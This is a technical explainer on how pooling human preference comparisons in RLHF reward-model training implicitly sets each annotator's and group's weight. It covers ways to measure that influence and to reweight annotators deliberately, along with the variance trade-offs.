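# Controlling how much each annotator and group counts when training a reward model

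## How reward models learn from comparisons, and why pooling sets weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their output. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as the stage of a longer post-training process that shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

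Annotators often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts, and found that the two groups disagreed substantially. The usual training procedure nevertheless pools all comparisons and discards the record of who made them. An annotator who labels sixteen times as much as another therefore counts sixteen times as much, although nobody decided this. Several training methods instead set each annotator's influence deliberately.

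### The Bradley-Terry loss and the policy step

A comparison records that one annotator judged response $y_w$ better than response $y_l$ for a prompt $x$. To turn such records into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

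A gap of zero means a 50% chance either way, and a gap of 1.39 means 80%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimizing the average of the negative log-probabilities over all $N$ comparisons:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

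The index $i$ in this loss runs over comparisons, and no term identifies the annotator. The loss remains standard. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which weights training data from mixed sources, uses it for its reward models. In the default design Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the internal representation of the last token into one number.

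The reward model then serves to train the policy $\pi$, the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model before this step, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, with $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

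Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that closed form to skip the separate reward model. It expresses the reward difference through the policy's own probabilities and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

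DPO's loss sums over the same anonymous comparisons, so pooling affects DPO the same way it affects reward model training. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, treat the two methods as equivalent for their analysis.

### What a pooled model fits when annotators differ

Take a single pair of responses, A and B. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers A, and let $\eta(u)$ be the share of this pair's comparisons that came from group $u$. A comparison drawn at random from the pool favours A with probability

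$$p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u.$$

If the reward model predicts A with probability $q$, its average loss on the pair is $-p^* \log q - (1-p^*)\log(1-q)$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero only at $q = p^*$, so the best single model reproduces the mixture's probability, and its reward gap between A and B is $\ln\big(p^*/(1-p^*)\big)$. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *MaxMin-RLHF* and describe it as implicit averaging over groups. They also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward parameters and those of a group with distinctive preferences. The bound is proportional to $1-\eta(u)$, so it is larger for smaller groups.

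Pooled training implicitly weights each group $u$ by its share $\eta(u)$, the chance that the group gives feedback on a given comparison. These shares depend on practical matters such as who signed up, how long they worked and which prompts they received. They can differ between comparisons, so a group with a tenth of the whole dataset can have nearly all the weight on a topic that few others labelled.

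Theoretical work tends to assume that this unevenness does not exist. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) defines the pooled preference as a plain average over annotators, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) draws an annotator uniformly at random for each query. A real dataset matches either assumption only if its annotators label about equally often.

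For example, suppose three raters compare the same two responses, A and B. Rater 1 gives 800 comparisons and always prefers A. Rater 2 gives 150 and rater 3 gives 50, and both always prefer B.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | P(A) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | A | B | B | | |
| Comparisons | 800 | 150 | 50 | | |
| Weight under pooling | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | ln 4 = 1.39 for A |
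| Weight with one share per person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | ln 2 = 0.69 for B |

Both cases use the same labels and differ only in the weights. The policy step then enlarges the difference. If the reference model produces A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, the pooled reward yields a policy that picks A 80% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $4^{10}$, about a million to one for A, whereas equal weight per person gives $2^{10}$, about a thousand to one for B. No rater in the example prefers A 80% of the time. *PEBS* (2026), a workshop paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, likewise notes that pooled fits in general describe an average rater who matches no actual annotator.

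In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ran an experiment in which the two "groups" were two sets of labelling instructions. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then had each model score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the pooled model was 68.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. Pooling the data had produced a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness that nobody had specified.

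The mixture result holds for each pair separately, but a single reward function cannot always match the mixture on every pair at once. Suppose three people with equal weight rank three responses as A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the same proportions that Dong and colleagues work through. Matching each proportion requires a reward gap of ln 2, so the three gaps would have to add up to 3 ln 2. For any reward function, they add up to zero, so some loss remains however large the model and the dataset are. Dong and colleagues also find that a richer internal representation can increase this part of the loss, because it lets the model distinguish responses whose comparisons form such a cycle.

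### The pooled ranking depends on the responses in the dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators' preferences differ and a prompt has more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks the responses by Borda count, which is named after an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof is short. Suppose the dataset builder draws both responses in each pair independently from a distribution $D$. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives for every response $y$

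$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[p^*(y \succ y')\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The argument requires plentiful data and a reward function that can give any response any score, a condition that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also places on the result.

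Borda count can choose a different option from the one most annotators prefer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority prefers blue to either other colour, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because everybody ranks it first or second.

It can also differ from the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of user. One type strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. The Borda counts in the table follow from these users' rewards when the three lengths appear equally often.

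| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Their margin in pooled reward is only about 0.01, so it would barely affect the policy at moderate $\beta$. Losing the strength of preferences is as much of an error as reversing the order. A comparison records only that type A prefers long to medium, and because the logistic curve flattens out, a gap of 3 moves the pooled probability much less than three gaps of 1 would.

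The Borda count averages over alternatives drawn from $D$, so the ranking can change with $D$ even when no annotator changes their mind. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common annotator types and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. To see how often this could matter, they estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The rewards were estimated from survey answers under a choice model, so the rate could differ for chatbot responses. Procaccia and colleagues found a related effect using language models as annotators. Adding near-duplicates of existing responses to the dataset shifted the rewards that the standard procedure learned.

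Reweighting annotators does not remove this second source of arbitrariness. Even if a developer weights everyone equally, the ranking still depends on which responses the annotators happened to compare.

### Whose labels, whose reward, whose welfare

In the three-rater example, a single number, the gap of 1.39 for A, settles three things that a developer could decide separately.

Some methods change whose labels the reward model fits, and in what proportion. Per-annotator normalization gives each person the same total weight, and importance weights shift the mix of people towards a chosen target population. Both change the weights $\eta(u)$ but still produce one reward function. Group robust preference optimization also changes the weights, shifting them during training towards the group with the highest loss.

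Another is whose reward the model predicts. Gölz and colleagues describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. A model with annotator-conditioned reward heads instead predicts a reward for each person or group. In the example, it would score A above B for rater 1 and B above A for the other two. Labelling volume would then mainly affect the shared layers and how precisely the model estimates each person's reward.

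That still leaves open whose welfare the policy should serve. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most feedback goes against responses about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes them rarer. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives a minority of information it badly needs. Shirali and colleagues give a similar example with numbers, in which 90% of users slightly favour a response that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive response has a reward of 1 for the majority and −10 for the minority, while the alternative has a reward of 0.5 for both. The alternative has the higher average reward, but the Borda count favours the offensive response. A developer might maximise the average reward, or the reward of the worst-off group, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Both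 aims require rewards that are comparable across people.

Anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal even the average reward across users. Shirali and colleagues prove this by adding a large group of indifferent users and scaling up everyone else's rewards to keep the average the same. The labels become closer to random even though the average hasn't changed, so no algorithm can recover the average from them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) does recover the average preference in a linear model, by also recording how long each choice took.

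The amount of welfare lost to pooling depends on the case. Gölz and colleagues study the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under RLHF. In the worst case, when the policy must stay near its reference model, this ratio grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. It is unbounded if the dataset builder samples the two responses in a correlated way. Shirali and colleagues found a milder effect in a simulation. They relabelled HH-RLHF with three invented user types who preferred different response lengths, and an ordinary pooled reward model still agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types shared raised agreement to 93.9%.

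The right weights also depend on why a developer consults annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles: annotators can extend the designers' own judgement, supply evidence about facts or community views, or have authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, disagreement is noise and there is little reason to correct for group membership. In the other two, Coyne argues, weighting by group may be warranted. Authority also requires a random or representative selection of people, so it would be hard to justify giving rater 1 a weight of 0.80 because they labelled more than the others.

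## Measuring who influences a pooled reward model

A developer can measure how much each annotator counts before deciding whether to change it. This requires the comparisons, a record of who made each one, and one ordinary pooled reward model.

### Step 1: Count comparisons per person and per group

Measuring influence starts with checking that each comparison still carries an annotator identifier, because public releases don't always keep one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three public datasets and lists HH-RLHF as the only one without annotator-level records. Its comparisons were probably spread very unevenly across annotators. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how the AI company Anthropic collected the data, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers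 had produced about 80% of it when the company was choosing whom to keep working with. Anthropic then gave every comparison equal weight. Without identifiers, nobody outside the company can check how much of the released version came from a few annotators.

If the data identify each annotator, the developer can compute each person's share $s_a$ of the comparisons. The developer can then summarize how concentrated the shares are with $1/\sum_a s_a^2$, the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration. For the three raters with 800, 150 and 50 comparisons, it is about 1.5.

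Other datasets range from very concentrated to nearly even in how much each annotator contributed. *WebGPT* (2021) gives figures for a question-answering system trained on the work of 56 contractors. For TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) reports that each of the five most active workers supplied at least 5,373 training comparisons. Together they supplied at least 26,865 of the 92,842 that *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts in the training split after some exclusions. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives shares for a set of TL;DR evaluation comparisons. The figures for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets built to capture varied preferences, come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

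| Dataset | Annotators | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, during collection | 115 in the released data | About 20 people gave about 80% |
| WebGPT, comparisons and demonstrations | 56 | Top 5 gave about 50% |
| TL;DR, training | | Top 5 gave at least 29% |
| TL;DR, evaluation | | Top 10 gave 30%, top 40 gave 80% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median 19 comparisons, mean 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median 67 comparisons, mean 65 |

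The most active person in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations, almost ten times the median of 26. Conversations had at most four turns, so this person supplied fewer than 1,000 comparisons, under 0.5% of the total.

Even when every annotator contributes equally, some groups can count more than others because they have more members. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 people that Zhang and colleagues balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of five countries. The subset has 775 people from India and 225 from France. If everyone labelled equally often, pooled training on this subset would give the Indian annotators as a group more than three times the weight of the French group. The tabulation should also break the counts down by topic and language.

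### Step 2: Measure gradient share

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss, and comparisons do not contribute equally to that gradient. Write $m_i = r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})$ for the margin, the amount by which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. The loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(m_i)$. Because $\sigma'(m) = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\sigma(-m_i)$, and the chain rule gives

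$$\nabla_\theta \ell_i = -\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \nabla_\theta r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the annotator's choice. It is 0.05 for a comparison the model fits with a margin of 3 and 0.95 for one it gets wrong by the same margin.

Annotators who often contradict the model therefore contribute more per comparison. The table shows the average factor for three kinds of annotator when the model predicts A with a probability of 80% or 95%. The last column gives the average signed pull on the reward gap, with positive values favouring A.

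| Annotator | Factor at 80% | Factor at 95% | Net pull at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Chooses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Always chooses B | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

A simple measure of annotator $a$'s gradient share is the sum of their factors divided by the sum over everyone:

$$g_a = \frac{\sum_{i \in a}\sigma(-m_i)}{\sum_{i}\sigma(-m_i)}.$$

This needs only the model's scores. A more exact version multiplies each factor by the length of the vector in square brackets, which requires computing a gradient for each comparison.

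In the three-rater example, the pooled model predicts A 80% of the time. Rater 1's factors add up to 800 × 0.2 = 160, rater 2's to 150 × 0.8 = 120 and rater 3's to 50 × 0.8 = 40. Their gradient shares are therefore 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, compared with count shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. The reward gap still favours A by 1.39, so raters 2 and 3 have not gained control of the result. At the minimum of the loss, the pulls towards A and B cancel, so each side has half the total regardless of how many comparisons favour it. At the start of training, when all margins are near zero, gradient shares match count shares.

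The useful figure is the ratio of gradient share to count share, which is 2.5 for raters 2 and 3 and about 0.6 for rater 1. A high ratio means that the model fits a rater badly, whether because the rater disagrees or because they label at random. Developers should compute the ratio on held-out comparisons, because a large model can memorize its training labels and shrink everyone's factors.

Influence functions estimate an annotator's effect more closely. They approximate how the loss on a validation set would change if one comparison had slightly more weight, and a developer can add up the estimates for each person. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to detect labeller biases in preference data and to guide non-expert labellers towards experts' judgements. The estimates depend on whose labels are in the validation set. If most come from the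 majority, sincere labels from a minority will look harmful.

### Step 3: Check how far consistency acts as weight

Two people who label equally often can still have unequal influence, because one may choose more consistently. A common way to represent this gives each annotator a parameter $\beta_a$:

$$P_a(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_a\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big).$$

An annotator with a high $\beta_a$ chooses almost deterministically, and one with $\beta_a = 0$ chooses at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that the likelihood depends only on the product of $\beta_a$ and the reward difference. Doubling all rewards and halving every $\beta_a$ therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. Pooled training sets $\beta_a = 1$ for everyone, so an annotator who chooses almost deterministically appears to have large reward differences.

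Suppose two annotators each give 100 judgements on the same kind of pair. The first chooses A 95 times and the second chooses B 60 times. Separate models fitted to each annotator would have reward gaps of 2.94 in favour of A and 0.41 in favour of B. The pool contains 135 votes for A out of 200, so the pooled model gives A a 67.5% chance of being chosen, with a gap of 0.73. The second annotator's labels mainly pull the prediction towards 50%.

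Whether the consistent person deserves the extra influence depends on why they are consistent. They may care more, but they may also follow a simple rule such as always picking the longer response. Hesitation can also have different causes. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses were acceptable, with three people assigned to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three. Someone who finds both responses acceptable but has to pick one may well choose differently next time.

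Consistency is also hard to estimate from a few labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fitted rewards to 20 comparisons from each simulated annotator. When a reward model can match all 20 choices, the unpenalized estimate grows without limit, so the fitting procedure penalized large weights.

Some methods estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their labels accordingly. Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model described in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), gives less weight to inconsistent annotators. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses a signed parameter, with negative values for people whose choices are systematically reversed. These models assume that everyone judges by one shared set of scores. With the three raters, a signed model can fit every label by giving rater 1 a positive parameter and the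 other two negative ones, but it would then count the other two raters' votes for B as evidence for A. Reversing all the signs and rewards would fit equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which side is "reversed". This approach can catch spammers and saboteurs, but it can also erase the preferences of a consistent minority.

### Step 4: Compare accuracy across groups, then leave one out

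The next measurement is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the pooled model scores the chosen response higher. It is calculated for each annotator and group and reported with a confidence interval. Average loss should be reported too, because accuracy ignores the size of the reward gap. Differences between annotators are easier to interpret when they judged the same items. PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so an annotator's low accuracy may only mean that their prompts were difficult. Community Alignment, by contrast, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

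*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) gives an example of accuracy by group, using 60 simulated raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. Twenty raters preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical or formal ones. The researchers trained a pooled model on 75% of the raters and tested it on the rest. They then grouped the data into three clusters by the style of the preferred responses and trained a separate model for each cluster.

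| Group, as labelled in the study | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 ("minority") | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 ("majority") | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 ("minority") | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The pooled model did worse than a coin toss overall, and separating the preferences helped every group. All three groups had the same number of raters, so the study does not show that a majority outvoted minorities. More likely, the groups' preferences conflicted and a single simple model could not represent them. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of group size more directly by varying the ratio of majority to minority data.

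The figures are also uncertain. The test set has about 240 comparisons, about 80 per group, which implies a standard error of more than 5 percentage points for each group's accuracy. Gopinadh and colleagues call the setting "noise-free", yet they built the raters to be only 80–85% consistent, which limits how accurate any model could be. They also don't explain how they separated the choices used to assign test raters to clusters from the choices they scored. If these overlapped, the results for the separate models would be too favourable.

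Retraining the model without a group's labels shows how that group changed it, whereas accuracy shows whose labels the model fits. In the three-rater example, the gap of 1.39 in favour of A rises to 1.67 without rater 3 and to 2.77 without rater 2. Without rater 1, every remaining label favours B. On real data, the developer should score the same held-out comparisons with both models and repeat the training with several random seeds. A control run should remove an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons, since a smaller dataset alone can change the model.

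Siththaranjan and colleagues in effect ran this kind of test on HH-RLHF, with labelling instructions in place of groups of people. A reward model trained without the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher about twice as often as one trained with them.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Low accuracy for an annotator can mean that they want something different or that they weren't paying attention. Developers have often used agreement to judge quality, which doesn't distinguish the two. For TL;DR, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how often labellers agreed with the researchers and dismissed the lowest-performing workers. Removing a dissenter this way sets their weight to zero before the audit begins.

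Most disagreement does not appear to come from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another dataset with several annotators per comparison. More than 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

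Repeated items can separate the causes for a particular annotator. Suppose one person chooses A with probability $p$ and another with probability $q$, and each judges the pair twice without remembering the first answer. The first person agrees with themselves with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the two people agree with each other with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Averaging the two self-agreement rates and subtracting the agreement between them leaves exactly

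$$(p-q)^2.$$

This difference is zero if two people have the same tendencies, however noisy their labels are. It is also positive when one person has a firm preference and the other guesses, so each person's self-agreement still needs checking.

In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, one annotator judged 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time, whereas different annotators agreed on 66.9% of pairs on average. If the other annotators were as consistent as this one, the difference of 0.228 would imply a typical gap of about 0.48 between two people's choice probabilities. That would be substantial disagreement, but only one annotator repeated the task.

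The repeated set should include both easy and close pairs, with the left-right order randomized. A careless annotator contradicts themselves even on easy pairs, while an indifferent one does so mainly on close pairs. A consistent dissenter repeats the same unusual choices. Community Alignment used attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt, and removed annotators who failed two or more during training.

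Inconsistency extends beyond a few bad workers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 683 cases in PRISM where someone had scored two near-identical items. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. These rating differences don't translate directly into an error rate for comparisons, because someone can use the scale differently from day to day and still prefer the same response.

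Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also skew the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not have used those traits to identify these annotators in advance.

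## Giving each annotator or group a chosen weight

The most direct way to change how much each annotator counts is to multiply the loss on each comparison by a chosen weight. The labels, the model and the policy step stay the same, and training still produces a single reward function. Researchers also use fixed weights as a baseline for methods that adjust weights during training, such as group robust preference optimization.

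### Equal weight per person, and other targets

Per-annotator normalization averages the loss within each annotator first and then across annotators. If there are $A$ annotators, annotator $a$ made $n_a$ comparisons and $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $i$, the objective is

$$L_{\mathrm{norm}}(r) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a}\ell_i(r).$$

In the three-rater example, each of rater 3's 50 comparisons counts sixteen times as much as each of rater 1's 800, so raters 1 and 3 each have a third of the total weight.

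The importance weight extends this to any target. If group $g$ supplied a share $s_g$ of the comparisons and the developer wants it to have a share $t_g$, each of its comparisons gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{t_g}{s_g}.$$

The group's total influence on the loss is then $s_g w_g = t_g$, though weighting can't give any influence to a group that supplied no comparisons. Treating each person as a group with $t = 1/A$ gives per-annotator normalization again. For the balanced subset of Community Alignment, equal shares for the five countries would require weights of 0.57 for Indian comparisons and 1.97 for French ones, if everyone labelled equally often. To give people within each group equal influence as well, a developer can weight each comparison in proportion to $t_g/(A_g n_a)$, where $A_g$ is the number of annotators in the group.

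Giving raters equal total weight does not guarantee them equal weight on every topic. Suppose rater 1 spreads 800 comparisons evenly over ten topics, while rater 3 makes all 50 of their comparisons on one of those topics. On that topic, pooling weights the two raters 80 to 50. After normalization, rater 3 counts ten times as much as rater 1 there, because rater 3's entire share is on that topic and only a tenth of rater 1's is. Calculating shares separately for each topic avoids this, but it leaves fewer comparisons per person in each calculation and requires larger weights.

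### Loss weights, balanced sampling and batches

A developer can apply the weights through the loss or through sampling. With loss weights, training draws comparisons uniformly and multiplies each loss by its weight. With balanced sampling, it draws an annotator at random and then one of that person's comparisons. Both methods give the same expected gradient. However, loss weights cause an occasional very large update when a batch includes a comparison from rater 3. Over 1,000 draws, balanced sampling would use each of rater 3's comparisons about 6.7 times and miss about two thirds of rater 1's.

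*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models, gives an early example of balancing the loss by prompt. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a prompt with four responses produced six comparisons and a prompt with nine produced 36. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because it saw each response up to $K-1$ times. They then kept each prompt's comparisons together in one batch element and divided the loss by the number of comparisons. Validation accuracy improved, and the model had to process each response only once.

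The same division gave every prompt equal weight, however many responses the labeller had ranked. Lambert still lists balancing comparisons per prompt as a variant of reward modelling. OpenAI also accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID, which limited any one customer's share of the prompts but did not balance the roughly 40 contractors who supplied the labels.

The way code handles batches can undo the intended weights. Some implementations divide a batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch. With one comparison per batch, the weight cancels and training is the same as pooling. With two, the three raters' expected shares are 68%, 23% and 9% instead of the intended third each. Larger batches come closer, but dividing by the number of comparisons in the batch avoids the problem. When several processors share a batch, they should all divide by the same number.

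A developer can also easily make the same correction twice. Combining balanced sampling with loss weights of $1/n_a$ would give rater 3 a share of 72%. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, instead weakens the comparisons that the developer wanted to strengthen, because batches containing heavily weighted comparisons are the most likely to exceed the limit.

### What equal weighting costs in variance

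Large weights make the result depend on fewer labels. Suppose a developer estimates an average, such as one component of the gradient, from independent comparisons with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}.$$

An unweighted average of $n$ comparisons has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

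$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For equal weight per person, each comparison has weight $1/n_a$. The weights add up to $A$ and their squares to $\sum_a 1/n_a$, so

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{A^2}{\sum_a 1/n_a}.$$

With 800, 150 and 50 comparisons, this is 9/0.0279, or about 322. Equal weighting therefore gives the developer the precision of about 322 comparisons after paying for 1,000. Discarding comparisons until each rater has 50 would instead leave only 150.

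This calculation treats the three raters as the whole population of interest. If they are a sample from a wider public, differences between people add a second source of error. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of people's true averages and $v_a$ the share of weight that person $a$ receives. If the number of comparisons people make is unrelated to their preferences, the estimate for the public has variance

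$$\sum_a v_a^2\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_a}\right).$$

For the three raters, pooling gives a variance of $0.665\,\tau^2 + \sigma^2/1000$, and equal weighting gives $0.333\,\tau^2 + \sigma^2/322$. Equal weighting is therefore more precise whenever $\tau^2$ exceeds about 0.6% of $\sigma^2$. For choices near 50–50, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25, so the threshold is a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points in people's choice probabilities. Extra labels from rater 1 mainly improve the estimate for rater 1 and add little information about everyone else. When annotators represent a larger population, equal weighting can reduce both bias and variance.

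### Tempering, clipping and minimum counts

If giving each person equal weight makes training too noisy, a developer can accept some bias in return for lower variance. Tempering divides each comparison's loss by $n_a^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives pooling and $\gamma = 1$ gives equal weight per person. At $\gamma = 1/2$, a person's total weight is proportional to the square root of their number of comparisons. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) notes that several earlier studies found this exponent to be robust in practice. Those studies weighted the classes a model had to predict, so the best exponent for annotators could differ.

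Clipping sets a maximum weight. For example, normalization gives rater 3's comparisons a weight of 6.67, where the average is 1, and a developer might cap this at 3.

The variance formula also suggests a compromise. The weights that minimize it are proportional to

$$\frac{n_a}{n_a + \sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

so additional labels raise a person's weight quickly at first and then hardly at all. Repeated items, described in the previous section, can supply $\tau^2$, because $(p-q)^2$ averaged over random pairs of people equals $2\tau^2$. Statisticians call this kind of compromise partial pooling. *PEBS* applies it to calibration by shrinking the parameters that rescale and shift rewards for each rater, which helps most when a rater has few labels.

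The table compares these options for the three raters, taking $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 25$ for illustration. The effective sample size describes the noise in estimates for these three people.

| Weighting | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Effective sample size | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1,000 | 1.39 for A |
| Square root of count | 59% | 26% | 15% | 755 | 0.38 for A |
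| Equal, capped at 3 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 502 | 0.37 for B |
| Partial pooling | 39% | 34% | 27% | 416 | 0.45 for B |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 322 | 0.69 for B |

Square-root weights keep most of the precision, but A remains the preferred response. Because the choice of compromise can determine which response wins, a developer should make that choice before seeing the result.

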